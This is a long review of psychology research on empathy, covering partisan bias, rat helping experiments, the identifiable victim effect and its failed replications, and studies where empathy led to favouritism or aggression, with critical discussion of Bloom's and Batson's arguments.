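Barack Obama blamed an "empathy deficit" for many of America's political problems. The political scientists Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020) suspected that more empathy might make political division worse. They used the Interpersonal Reactivity Index to measure empathic concern in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans in May 2016. They then compared people with the lowest possible score and people with the highest, holding other characteristics constant:

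| Outcome | Change in probability from lowest to highest concern |
|---|---|
| Giving one's own party the best possible rating and the other party the worst | +0.14 |
| Giving the other party the worst possible rating | +0.27 |
| Not minding at all if a relative married someone from the other party or a neighbour put up its campaign sign | +0.32 |

The more concerned people thought worse of the other party but were more comfortable having its supporters around. Someone who worries about poor families may well detest a party she thinks will hurt them, and still get on with a neighbour who votes for it. The survey measured feelings about parties, not how much participants felt for individual opponents. The figures also exaggerate the differences between ordinary people, because few score near the bottom of the concern scale, and one standard deviation was only 18% of its length.

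In a follow-up experiment, 1,232 students read about a campus protest against a speaker known for inflammatory attacks on Democrats or, in half the cases, on Republicans. A protester hit a bystander who was trying to listen, and the university cancelled the speech. Students low in concern were about equally willing to silence either speaker. Among students one standard deviation above the average in concern, support for silencing the speaker was 3.77 out of 7 when the speaker had attacked their own party and 3.22 when the speaker had attacked the other party. These students were also more likely to find the bystander's injury at least slightly funny when she had come to hear someone who attacked their own party, with a predicted probability of 68%, compared with 54% when the speaker had attacked the other party.

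This result counts against the idea that caring people are naturally tolerant. But concern had no such partisan effect on the other two measures. Students who scored higher on concern felt more sympathy for the bystander and were less keen to punish the protesters, whichever party was involved. The researchers measured concern as a lasting trait, so their results don't show what would happen if someone came to feel more concern for a particular opponent.

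Perspective-taking, as the questionnaire measures it, did not significantly reduce partisan bias in the experiment. *Empathic concern and perspective taking have opposite effects on affective polarization* (2024) returns to this question and finds what its title states. Studies that combine the two kinds of empathy into one score could therefore miss both effects.

People probably feel less empathy for political opponents partly because they morally disapprove of them. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* found that people felt more empathy for political allies than for opponents, and that the difference was larger among liberals. The paper attributes this to liberals' harsher moral judgment of their opponents. If that is right, someone who set empathy aside and reasoned from the same judgment might treat opponents no better.

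### Rats and strangers

Rats also help each other selectively. In the usual experiment, a rat can open a door to release another rat from a narrow tube. *Why help others?* (Chen, Han and Yin, 2023) reports that rats open the door more for a trapped cage-mate than for a toy rat or an empty tube. When a second tube contained food, most rats freed the cage-mate first.

To test whether the rats simply wanted company, researchers let the free rat release a soaked rat into a separate dry compartment, where the two could not touch. The free rats still did it. In another experiment, similar to Batson's escape studies, rats took longer to open the door when they could retreat into a dark room instead. They may therefore have been acting partly to relieve their own distress, and none of these experiments shows that a rat wants another rat to be better off for that other rat's sake.

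In 2014, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tested which trapped strangers a rat would free. Rats freed strangers of their own strain, but not of a strain they had never lived with. After living with one rat from the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own.

Genetic similarity therefore can't explain whom these rats helped. They helped the kinds of rat they were familiar with, which gives some support to both sides. Bloom can argue that partiality must be very basic, since it appears even in an animal without ideologies. His critics can reply that a single cage-mate was enough to change which rats were helped. Age may also matter. Chen and colleagues describe a later experiment in which young rats helped members of both groups, although brain regions linked to empathy were still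 more active when the trapped rat belonged to their own group. Similarly, Čolić found biased neural responses in people whose behaviour often showed no bias.

### Attempts to widen empathy

In 1997, Batson and his colleagues asked some participants to imagine the feelings of one member of a stigmatised group, such as a young woman with AIDS, a homeless man or a convicted murderer, and asked others to stay objective. Those who imagined the person's feelings later reported more favourable attitudes to the whole group. With the murderer, this difference appeared only when the researchers contacted participants again a week or two later. Batson proposes that feeling for one person makes us value their welfare, and that this concern can extend to others in the group if membership is part of why the person is suffering. But instructions to stay objective reduce concern below its normal level, so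 part of the difference may come from participants who held back their sympathy.

In a 2016 study by Hein and colleagues, participants expected painful shocks, and another person gave up money to spare them. The helper came from an out-group for some participants and from their own group for others. Those helped by an outsider later showed stronger insula responses to the pain of a *different* outsider. The increase was greater in people whose brain responses had shown more surprise at the help. They had expected little from the outsider, and learning that they were wrong about one person changed how they responded to another. David might respond differently to people at the rival firm if one of them had once got him out of trouble.

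In *Minding the Gap*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe used short descriptions of the people involved to narrow the gap between participants' empathy for their own group and for other groups. The descriptions worked by drawing attention away from group membership and towards what people were thinking and feeling. They did not raise participants' empathy overall. The narrowing is hard to explain if the gap is a fixed feature of empathy.

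People may also be partial because they think they ought to be. In Fowler, Law and Gaesser (2021), participants judged it morally better to feel more empathy for someone close than for someone distant, but they thought best of people who felt equal empathy for everyone. This suggests that many people would like their empathy to be less partial. The experiments measured what participants admired in others, so they don't show that people can make their own empathy less partial.

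A simple way to reduce favouritism towards one's own group is to tell people that empathy won't run out. People who think of empathy as a limited resource may save it for their own side. In *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality*, Hasson and colleagues recorded whether participants chose to greet someone with a hug or a handshake. In the control group, 84% chose to hug a member of their own group and 70% an outsider. Among participants encouraged to think of empathy as unlimited, the figure was 86% for both.

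*Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets, 2025) tested the idea much more thoroughly, in five preregistered studies with 4,776 participants. Black and white Americans read about a poor man of the other race or of their own, other Americans read testimonies from Syrian refugees, and Democrats and Republicans responded to each other. Beforehand, participants read a few sentences claiming, depending on the study, that empathy is unlimited, that it is limited, that people can improve it or that others expect it of them. A control group read about something else.

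The encouraging messages generally failed to increase either empathy or donations, and telling people that empathy is limited often reduced their empathy. This may explain part of the original success. Two of Hasson's earlier experiments compared people who read that empathy was unlimited with people who read that it was limited, so a difference between the groups could come entirely from the discouraging message. That would not explain the hugs, because that experiment compared the encouraging message with a control group. But it had fewer than 90 people in each condition, and choosing a greeting is very different from giving up money.

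Longer training hasn't clearly solved the problem either. Tagesson and colleagues describe a programme in which new college students spent about three hours learning about empathy and practising a speech on it. Eight weeks later they were better at reading other people's positive emotions, but they felt no more empathy for outsiders. Instruction may be a poor substitute for experiences like those of Hein's participants and Ben-Ami Bartal's rats.

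### People who help distant strangers

If partiality were inherent in empathy, the most empathic people should be among the most partial. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) compared two groups of people who do a great deal for strangers with 176 similar people from the general population. One group was 65 people who had donated organs to someone they didn't know. The other was 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.

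The organ donors tended to be unusually empathic and the effective altruists unusually good at reasoning. Effective altruists reported giving away about 16% of their income, organ donors about 10% and the comparison group about 4%. Compared with that group, both donors and altruists approved more strongly of people who passed over someone close to them to do more good for a distant stranger. When they could keep a small sum or give a larger one to somebody else, they also gave more often than the comparison group, whether the recipient was close to them or distant, and the organ donors gave most often.

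Empathy and reasoning each independently predicted more impartial helping, and the most impartial people often had a lot of both. These results are hard to reconcile with Bloom's claim that we would be fairer with less empathy. But they are correlations, and people who give a kidney to a stranger are very unusual. Their empathy might be impartial because they already believed that strangers matter as much as friends. In that case, more empathy could make someone without this belief more devoted to his friends.

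Studies of ordinary people also link general empathy to better treatment of outsiders. *The negative impact of xenophobia on compassion with suffering out-group members* reports that xenophobia reduced compassion for outsiders less in people with more trait empathy. PsyPost's *How empathy and race shape American attitudes toward refugees* (2026) describes research in which empathy predicted support for refugees better than age or education did, among both Black and white Americans. But the empathy measure included feeling protective towards vulnerable groups, which is already close to supporting refugees.

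### What would settle the question

The two accounts make different predictions:

| Situation | If partiality belongs to empathy | If it comes from attitudes and circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| The groups are equally familiar and have no quarrel | People still feel more for their own group | The gap mostly disappears |
| People come to feel more empathy in general | The gap grows | The gap stays the same or shrinks |
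| People help out of duty or calm compassion instead | They become fairer | They stay about as partial |

Yalçın compared the accounts directly, using stories about Turkish and Syrian characters. In studies of 191 and 206 people, participants' attitudes to the two groups predicted how much more they empathised with one than with the other, while their general level of empathy did not. This only modestly supports the view that attitudes cause the gap. General empathy would also fail to predict the gap if empathy were equally partial in everyone, and people who say they like one group more than the other have nearly said already which group they will empathise with more.

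The second study also tried to increase empathy to see whether the gap would grow. The procedure failed to increase it, so researchers could not run this test, the most informative part of the experiment. Tagesson's messages also failed to increase empathy, and perspective-taking instructions hardly raise concern above its usual level. Researchers need a reliable way to increase empathy before they can test whether the gap grows with it.

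So far, the evidence better supports the view that circumstances control most of the bias. The football fans in Čolić's study showed bias about football but not about everyday accidents, and a rat's upbringing determined which strangers it would free. But the bias also appears between meaningless groups, so people seem to need very little encouragement to favour their own side.

The table's last row matters most for Bloom's advice, because he wants people to replace empathy with compassion and reasoning. An experimenter could test whether compassion makes people fairer than empathy does by asking some participants to share the feelings of a fellow fan and a rival, and others to wish both of them well without sharing their feelings. Each participant would then divide a fixed sum between the two. If both groups favoured the fellow fan equally, replacing empathy with compassion would not have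 made the division fairer.

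## Does empathy respond to numbers?

Bloom calls empathy insensitive to numbers, meaning that even a person with no favourites among strangers might care as much about one of them as about fifty. The usual evidence is the *identifiable victim effect*, the claimed tendency to give more to one described person than to many people known only as a number. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) opens with "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and received over $700,000 from the public. Donors also gave more than $48,000 to rescue a dog from a ship adrift near Hawaii.

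Such stories combine several factors. Jessica had a name, she was alone, and she was the only child in the well, so rescuing her solved the whole problem. People are more impressed by saving ten lives out of 200 than ten out of several million, and one out of one is the highest possible proportion. Experimenters therefore have to test separately whether knowing who the victim is affects donors, and whether help declines as the number of victims rises, which psychologists call *compassion fade*.

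### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied both things at once. Their 247 Israeli students read about one sick child, or eight, who would die without an expensive drug. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels in either case, so the same gift did eight times as much good when there were eight children. These are the average amounts, in shekels, that students said they would give:

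| What students learned about the children | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Details made a difference only when there was a single child, and only the version with a photograph differed reliably from the version without details. The averages are imprecise because each condition had about 30 students, and their answers varied very widely. Giving the child's age seems to have cut donations almost in half, which makes no sense and is probably due to chance.

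In a later experiment, 78 students could give real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one photographed child and 3.22 for eight.

Students in that experiment also reported feeling more "worried, upset and sad" about one child than about eight, and those who felt this more strongly gave more. Their ratings of "sympathy and compassion" were about the same for one child (5.34 out of 7) as for eight (5.54), and did not predict how much they gave. This is some evidence against the view that empathic concern causes the effect. Kogut and Ritov suggest that people feel obliged to report sympathy, so the ratings may not reflect real differences. They also can't tell whether the students were distressed for the child or uncomfortable themselves.

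### Rokia and the millions

Small and colleagues paid people on an American campus $5 for a survey and then gave them a letter from the charity Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing starvation. Another had only statistics, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. A later experiment left out the lesson and added a letter that featured both Rokia and the statistics.

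| Letter | Average donation |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (121 people)** | |
| Statistics | $1.17 |
| Rokia | $2.83 |
| Statistics, after the lesson | $1.26 |
| Rokia, after the lesson | $1.36 |
| **Later experiment (159 people)** | |
| Statistics | $1.14 |
| Rokia | $2.38 |
| Rokia with the statistics | $1.43 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia. If this result is right, it is a problem for Bloom, who wants reasoning to correct our sympathies, because it suggests that thinking about the bias reduces help for some people without increasing it for others. Small and colleagues don't think deliberation always has this effect. They cite an experiment on people with AIDS in which liberals helped those they blamed for their illness as much as those they didn't, unless a second task kept them from thinking it over.

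They attribute Rokia's advantage to sympathy, but their own data only partly support this. Participants who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics. Feelings and donations were more closely correlated among people who read about her without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39). The letters also differed in several ways besides the number of victims, so the experiment can't show that the number mattered.

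### From one child to two

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, propose that feeling starts to weaken with the second victim. They showed Swedish students one child, either Rokia or a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or both children together. When students imagined having up to 70 kronor to give, they offered an average of 37.7 to one child and 26.3 to the pair. When they gave real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5. This smaller difference is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that two children might receive more.

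A donor could also have a good reason not to give more to two children here, since thirty kronor buys the same amount of food whether one child eats it or two share it. Giving the same amount is a clearer mistake in Kogut and Ritov's story, where the money would save everyone in the group.

In another experiment, 131 students said what they would give to one child, to unrelated children, or to the same children described as a family and photographed together. They offered 31.8 kronor for one child, 25.9 for two unrelated children and 20.0 for eight, but 32.9 for a family of two and 32.1 for a family of eight. Presenting the children as a family removed the decline, although students still offered about the same for eight children as for one.

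Västfjäll and colleagues measured "compassion" by asking students how positive they felt about *donating* and, in one experiment, by recording activity in the muscles used for smiling. Both declined as the number of children rose. But a student may smile because she looks forward to the pleasure of giving, and that pleasure could weaken without any loss of concern for the children.

### What larger studies found

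The identifiable victim effect has been very small in larger studies. In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and receiving help, which means identification accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in helping. Even this may be too high, because the three most powerful studies in the set found almost no effect, according to *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*. One of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

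Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same results and found signs that studies were more likely to be published if they found the effect. After correcting for this, they estimated the average correlation at 0.002. They also repeated the Rokia study and found no support for the effect. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists this replication as failed. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was about 0.3%.

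*Revisiting the impact of singularity* reports a similar failure to replicate Kogut and Ritov's second experiment. The 1,835 Americans in the analysis imagined having $5 to give to either one sick child or eight. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details made a reliable difference to donations, distress or concern. Many participants offered the full $5, which could have hidden differences, but the same scale did detect that people offered less to children described as Russian than to children described as American.

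Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, report five studies with 7,996 participants in which identifying a child affected emotions but did not raise donations. In one study, a personal letter from parents about a child with cancer aroused more emotion than a description of a hospital's work, but participants offered less money. These results count against the simple account that a photograph increases donations by arousing emotion.

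The evidence for compassion fade is stronger than the evidence for the identification effect. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, concludes that larger groups of victims receive less help. However, a meta-analysis can inherit the biases of the studies it pools, and *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between appeals showing one victim and appeals showing many. I would put more weight on the large replications than on the small original experiments, although participants in several of the replications gave only imaginary money.

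### A limit on feeling, or a way to avoid it?

Psychologists had meanwhile been arguing over why compassion fades. Slovic and his colleagues think our capacity to feel is limited. We can form a clear picture of one child and respond to it, but not of a crowd. In 2011, Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne suggested instead that people could feel more for a crowd but dampen the feeling because helping so many looks expensive and upsetting.

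The two explanations make different predictions about people who don't expect anyone to ask them for help. If feeling is limited, their compassion should still fade as the number of victims grows. If people dampen their compassion to avoid the burden of helping, it shouldn't fade, because they expect no such burden.

Cameron and Payne showed 120 participants either one or eight children from Darfur. Some knew they would have to say how much they would donate, and the rest expected only to rate their emotions. Participants who expected a request felt more compassion for one child than for eight, while the others felt more for the eight. The result fits the damping explanation well, and Zaki and others have cited it as evidence that people choose whether to feel empathy.

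*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) points out a flaw in how the original study measured compassion. One of the nine questions asked whether it was appropriate to give money to the children. Everybody answered it, so even participants who were not supposed to be thinking about donations were reminded of them. The replication used the original materials with 1,177 people and put the money question first for some and last for others.

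Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request, and moving the question did not change this result. They also felt worse after seeing eight children than after seeing one. Their hypothetical donations did not reliably depend on the number of children.

The replication removes this experiment's main evidence for damping, though Cameron and Payne's paper included two other studies. It also does not establish the rival explanation, a limit on feeling, because compassion did not fade as the number of victims rose. At most, the result suggests a weaker limit, in which feeling rises with the number of victims but much more slowly. An eightfold increase in the number of children accounted for only about 2% of the variation in compassion.

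Västfjäll and colleagues have another argument against damping. In their experiments, a pleasant feeling declined as the number of children rose, but negative feelings did not. People trying to protect themselves would show the opposite pattern. This is a good argument if the decline is real, but the evidence comes from the smaller studies.

### How a donor might split $100

Suppose a donor has $100 to divide between a programme that saves one person and one that saves fifty. Each programme costs $5,000, and each dollar pays for an equal share of the result. The donor splits the money according to how strongly he feels for the people each programme would save.

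If his feeling is proportional to the number of people, he feels fifty times as much for the larger group. He therefore gives one part in 51 to the single person, or $1.96, and the other $98.04 to the fifty. If his feeling is flat, he gives each programme $50. If it falls, so that he feels half as much for the fifty as for the one, he gives the single person two-thirds. The table adds a donor whose feeling rises slowly, with the square root of the number:

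| How feeling changes with numbers | To the one | To the fifty | Lives saved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $1.96 | $98.04 | 0.98 |
| Rises slowly | $12.39 | $87.61 | 0.88 |
| Flat | $50.00 | $50.00 | 0.51 |
| Falls by half | $66.67 | $33.33 | 0.35 |

Most of the harm comes from feeling that doesn't rise with the number of people in need. A donor whose feeling stays flat saves almost half a life less than one whose feeling rises in proportion, and a donor whose feeling falls loses another sixth. So even if compassion never fades, a donor who feels the same about one person and fifty will waste a lot of his money.

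The proportional donor, too, could save slightly more lives on average by giving all $100 to the larger programme, which would save one. A donor who wants to save as many people as possible should give each additional dollar where it does the most good, rather than divide his money according to his feelings, however closely they match the numbers.

The example also makes the comparison easier than usual, because the donor sees both programmes together. Moche and colleagues report that people usually prefer to help more victims when they compare the options side by side. In ordinary life, an appeal for one child may arrive on Monday and an appeal for a famine on Thursday, so donors don't see the two together.

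### Can empathy count?

The claim that one victim moves people more than many is now doubtful. The weaker claim that people give barely more help when the same money would save more lives still stands. In the replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment, people gave no more money for eight children than for one, although the drug would have cured all eight for the same price. Small budgets may explain some of this, since someone with $5 can't give $40. But budgets don't limit concern, and participants' ratings of concern did not rise reliably either.

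It is less clear that affective empathy causes this insensitivity to numbers. Participants in these experiments mostly reported their sympathy, compassion and distress, and the experiments did not measure whether they shared the victims' feelings. If sympathy and compassion hardly respond to numbers, the compassion that Bloom recommends has much the same fault, and people need reasoning to take the number of victims into account.

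Reasoning doesn't automatically make people more generous. Moche and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which encouraging people to deliberate lowered donations to a single victim without raising donations to many victims, as in the Rokia study. A more promising method is *unit asking*, in which donors say what they would give to one child before deciding what to give to the whole group. In Moche's first study, this raised the average offer for 20 poor children's Christmas presents from $47 to $90. The method resembles Persson and Savulescu's advice to imagine one member of a group and then remember that the others matter just as much. The offers were hypothetical, however, so the study doesn't show how much people would give if they had to pay.

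## When empathy leads to unfairness or aggression

A donor who gives to the child in a photograph may not be thinking about the other children. Batson wanted to know what people do when they have to think about the others, because helping the person they feel for means passing over someone else. If concern produces a wish for one person's welfare, as he claims, that wish should sometimes conflict with fairness, as a selfish wish does.

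### Sheri Summers and the waiting list

*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) reports two experiments that tested whether empathy can lead people to act unfairly. In the first, the researchers led some participants to feel empathy for one of a group of workers, then had all participants act as supervisors and assign the workers to tasks. In the second, participants learned about Sheri Summers, a sick child on a waiting list, and could move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children in greater need.

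In both experiments, participants mostly acted fairly if the researchers had not led them to feel empathy. Those who felt empathy for the worker or for Sheri were significantly more likely to favour her.

In the supervisor experiment, the participants who showed favouritism agreed with everyone else that it was less fair and less moral, so they had not come to believe, out of concern, that they were doing the right thing. This also helps answer a worry that the instructions in Batson's earlier experiments might make people feel morally obliged to help. People who favour someone out of obligation would not usually call the favour less moral.

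Instructions to stay objective lower concern, so detachment may explain some of the difference by making people fairer than usual. That would still be useful to anyone who manages a waiting list.

Concern can conflict with honesty too. Lupoli et al. (2017) made some participants feel compassion for the writer of a bad essay, then had all the participants give feedback on it. Compassion made them more likely to tell a kind lie, and in a second study, people who were generally more compassionate also lied more. If Maria shows David a poor job application and he praises it, he will spare her feelings, but she may miss out on an interview as a result.

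Concerned people don't always choose immediate comfort, though. In the discussion of his essay for the National Humanities Center, Batson describes research by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which helping brought a short-term benefit. For half the participants, the help they gave could also do long-term harm, and those in this group who felt concern helped less. Perhaps people tell kind lies because they aren't thinking about the later harm. If so, a reminder might be enough to stop them.

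### One person or the group

In a *social dilemma*, each member of a group does better by looking after himself, but everyone does worse if they all do so. Suppose that David, Maria and two colleagues each have £120. Any money they put into a common pot grows by half, and the four of them share it equally. This is what happens to David's £120:

| David's choice | David gets | Maria gets | Each of the others gets | Total |
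|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts it in the pot | £45 | £45 | £45 | £180 |
| Keeps it | £120 | £0 | £0 | £120 |
| Gives it to Maria | £0 | £120 | £0 | £120 |

Discussions of social dilemmas usually focus on people who keep the money for themselves. Batson and his colleagues also let participants give it to one person, and those who felt empathy for one member of the group gave to that person at the group's expense. In the example, when David gives money to Maria, the group loses exactly as much as if he had kept it.

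Batson and Ahmad (2009), in *Empathy-induced altruism*, go further and claim that in some circumstances altruism threatens the collective good more than self-interest does. One likely reason is that people disapprove of greed. David's colleagues would complain if he pocketed the £120, and he would probably be ashamed, but they might admire him for giving it to a friend who had just lost her job. Batson also says he found in his work on social dilemmas that concern adds to self-interest instead of replacing it, so both motives can reduce the pot.

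However, the group doesn't have to lose. In three later experiments with Spanish participants, people who felt a lot of empathy for one group member gave that person more without giving the group less. If David gives Maria money he would otherwise have kept, the group still gets the same amount.

### Cooperating with someone who has cheated

When only two people are involved, there is no third person to treat unfairly, and concern for the other person should make cooperation easier. Psychologists test this with the *prisoner's dilemma*. In a simple version, David and a stranger each have £10, which they can keep or give to the other, and any money they give doubles. They end up with £20 each if both give and £10 each if both keep. But whatever the stranger does, David is £10 better off if he keeps his own money.

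Batson and Moran (1999), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 women students play the game once. Those led to feel empathy for the other player cooperated more, under both descriptions of the game used in the study.

The stronger test is whether people cooperate after the other player has refused to. If David knows that the stranger has kept his £10, he can no longer hope that they will both gain, because handing over his own money will leave him with nothing and the stranger with £30. Batson and Ahmad (2001), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, put participants in this position. Even then, those who felt for the other player were more likely to cooperate. This is good evidence for an altruistic motive, because they played only once and could expect nothing in return.

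It is less clear whether they acted *well*. David's £10 gives the stranger £20, so it does more good than it costs, but it also rewards someone who has just taken advantage of him. If the two of them played again, the stranger would have no reason to behave better.

In *A dual-edged sword*, Sautter, Littvay and Bearnes found that people with a more empathic disposition did not cooperate more in repeated games. This doesn't contradict Batson's results, because a general tendency to feel for others is different from concern for a particular player, and repeated play gives people time to get annoyed. But it makes it risky to assume that empathic people will cooperate more in a long working relationship.

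### Harming a rival

Concern for one person might also lead people to hurt someone else. Buffone and Poulin (2014) looked for this effect in a survey and an experiment, reported in *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others*. Bloom took their results as evidence that caring about one person can cause baseless aggression towards another.

In the experiment, 162 students read a letter from another student who had just bought a car and was short of money. The writer was either frightened about this or fairly relaxed. Half the participants tried to imagine how the writer felt, and the other half read objectively. The participants then learned that the writer would compete against a stranger in a maths test for $20. They decided how much hot sauce the stranger would have to eat, supposedly to help study how pain affects performance.

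The psychologist Tom Farsides (2015), in *Can empathy foster baseless aggression?*, gives the average amounts, apparently on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (three teaspoons):

| | Read objectively | Imagined the writer's feelings |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer frightened** | 3.57 | 4.70 |
| **Writer relaxed** | 4.64 | 3.91 |

When the writer was frightened, participants who imagined the writer's feelings gave the stranger about half a teaspoon more. In the University at Buffalo's *Can love make us mean?* (2014), Poulin says this happens because we want to benefit the person we care about and somebody else is in the way, and that it has nothing to do with anger. He compares it to parents who do something destructive to their child's competitor.

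Farsides thinks the experiment doesn't show that empathy leads to aggression. The 4.70 is almost the same as the 4.64 from participants who read objectively about someone who wasn't worried, and they had no obvious reason to be aggressive. The unusual figure is the 3.57 from participants who read objectively about a frightened person. Reading that way may have made them less willing to hand out hot sauce, for reasons nobody has explained. He also found no report of a check that the instructions changed how much empathy participants felt. And because the experimenters had told participants in capital letters that they were studying pain, participants gave some of the sauce out of obedience.

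He also suggests that participants may have wanted to help the writer win, which he would not call aggression. This makes less difference than he implies, because the stranger has done nothing wrong and eats the extra hot sauce either way.

The survey of 69 students is weaker still. Participants recalled a conflict between someone they cared about and another person, and the researchers counted how many kinds of confrontation (physical, verbal or other) they had taken part in, so a mother who politely asked her son to be nicer to his wife would count as aggressive. Forty-three participants had not confronted anyone. People who felt more empathy confronted the other person less when the conflict had done their loved one little emotional harm, but there was no reliable link when it had done a lot.

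Buffone and Poulin also report that the effects depended on participants' variants of certain hormone-receptor genes. Dividing small samples by genes makes chance findings more likely. The hot sauce finding is plausible, but the experiment needs a larger replication that includes a group given no reading instructions.

### Punishing someone who was unfair

The target of aggression may deserve it. Weng, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, studied this case using a game played for money. One player had 100 points, worth $10, and decided how much to share with a second player who had none. A third player, who had 50 points, watched. In one version, the third player could help the second, who received two points for each one spent. In the other, the third player could punish the first, who lost two points for each one spent. The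 researchers focused on third players who saw the first player share a quarter of the money or less.

Among the 89 people who could help, those who scored higher on the empathic concern questionnaire gave more, with a correlation of 0.24. Among the 89 who could punish, the correlation between concern and punishment was zero. Among the 37 who chose to punish, people higher in concern punished less (a correlation of −0.30), but this result was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for eight other variables, which is a lot for 37 people. Most of the link came from 21 people who had been stingy when they had money to share. The evidence that concern softens punishment is therefore weak. The finding that concern is modestly linked to helping victims, but not to punishing offenders, is more solid.

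Weng and colleagues also tried to increase compassion. For half an hour a day over two weeks, one group practised wishing other people well, including someone they were in conflict with, while another practised less upsetting ways to think about their own bad experiences. Afterwards the compassion group spent an average of $1.14 on helping the victim, compared with $0.61 in the other group. The two groups punished about equally. But the helping result comes from only 30 people, because the researchers left out nine others who did not believe they were playing with real people. The compassion group also gave about as much as people without any training, and the gap came mainly from the other group giving less than untrained people.

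These results may differ from those of the hot sauce experiment because, in that experiment, the harm might help the frightened student win $20. In Weng's punishment game, taking money from the unfair player gave the victim nothing, so someone who only wanted the victim to be better off had no reason to do it. In the team's earlier work, participants could take points from the unfair player and pass them to the victim, and those with more concern transferred more, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, concern makes people willing to harm someone when it helps the person they care about, whether or not the person they harm has done anything wrong.

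Weng and colleagues describe research in which groups cooperated more over time when members could pay to punish those who didn't contribute. If concern does not motivate people to punish, then anger or a sense of fairness has to.

People may also feel concern for the offender. In a comment on Batson's essay, Jodi Halpern recalls two South African widows who visited their husbands' murderer, Eugene de Kock, in prison. They saw him chained and despairing, felt tender towards him and came to trust his apology. Halpern wonders whether their concern made them less sceptical than they should have been.

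### Altruism and justice as separate motives

Batson concludes that wanting to help a particular person and wanting to uphold a moral principle, which he calls *principlism*, are separate motives. They can lead to the same act, as when the person you feel for also has the strongest claim, or to opposite acts. He distinguishes both from *collectivism*, the wish to benefit a group.

The philosopher Karsten Stueber doubts that empathy and justice are so separate. He agrees that it would be unfair to move one patient up a transplant list because you have come to feel for her. But he thinks we see this partly because we know we would feel the same for everyone else on the list if we knew about them. Justice would then depend on empathy, much as Adam Smith believed.

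Batson replies that Smith was explaining how people *judge* what is right, while he is asking what moves them to act. Stueber may be right about judgement without undermining Batson's conclusion, because the supervisors who favoured one worker judged the matter as everyone else did but acted on a different motive.

Batson thinks altruism and the wish to follow moral principles could make up for each other's weaknesses. Altruism can be powerful, but it extends only to the people we care about. Moral principles cover everyone, but in his research the wish to follow them has been "disturbingly weak", and people easily find excuses for ignoring it. He therefore recommends arousing compassion for the victims of injustice, so that both motives favour the same act, and cites the American writer Jonathan Kozol as an example. This won't work when the person we feel for would benefit from an injustice,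 as Sheri would have.

### Choosing among many

People who have to divide something scarce can't assume that their concern will match each recipient's need. In a 2005 experiment, Batson and colleagues had women students read about Kayla, who was struggling to recover from a broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. Participants rated her need almost identically in all four versions, between 7.1 and 7.4 out of 9. But they felt significantly less concern for the student (4.25 out of 7) than for the child (5.42), the dog (5.22) or the puppy (4.84).

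Batson takes this as a sign that concern for strangers grew out of parental care. Whatever the explanation, a charity that divided its money by how much concern its staff felt would spend more on the dog than on a student they thought needed help just as much.

Telling people to be fair may not prevent this, since Batson's supervisors already knew that favouritism was unfair. It seems safer to set the criteria before anyone meets the candidates, and to have one person comfort a patient and another decide her place on the waiting list. Stueber's argument suggests instead that the person deciding should learn about every candidate in the same detail, which might work for a few candidates but probably not for hundreds.

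Applying strict criteria can also give the wrong result. A nurse who feels for Sheri may notice that her file understates how ill she is, which a stranger reading the file would miss. The nurse should then ask for a new assessment under the rules that apply to every child. Sheri may move up the list, but only if her need justifies it.

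## Can people care without sharing feelings?

The nurse who asks for Sheri's new assessment cares about her, perhaps without feeling any of her fear. Bloom's argument depends on most people being able to care in this way, but Persson and Savulescu suspect that compassion comes from empathy and shares its biases. In *Empathy and Its Discontents*, Bloom (2017) claims that compassion and empathy differ in the brain and in how they affect behavior.

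### Training people in empathy and in compassion

Some of the brain evidence began when Tania Singer's group scanned Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk, as she describes in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025). The day before, he had watched a documentary about starving, neglected children in an orphanage. When he tried only to share the children's pain, activity rose in the anterior insula and the midcingulate cortex, as it does in most people who watch someone in pain, and he found the experience very distressing. When he meditated on compassion for the same children, activity rose instead in regions that researchers connect with reward and positive feeling, and he reported warmth, love and a wish for the children's relief. But Ricard had meditated for years, and he knew which state the researchers wanted.

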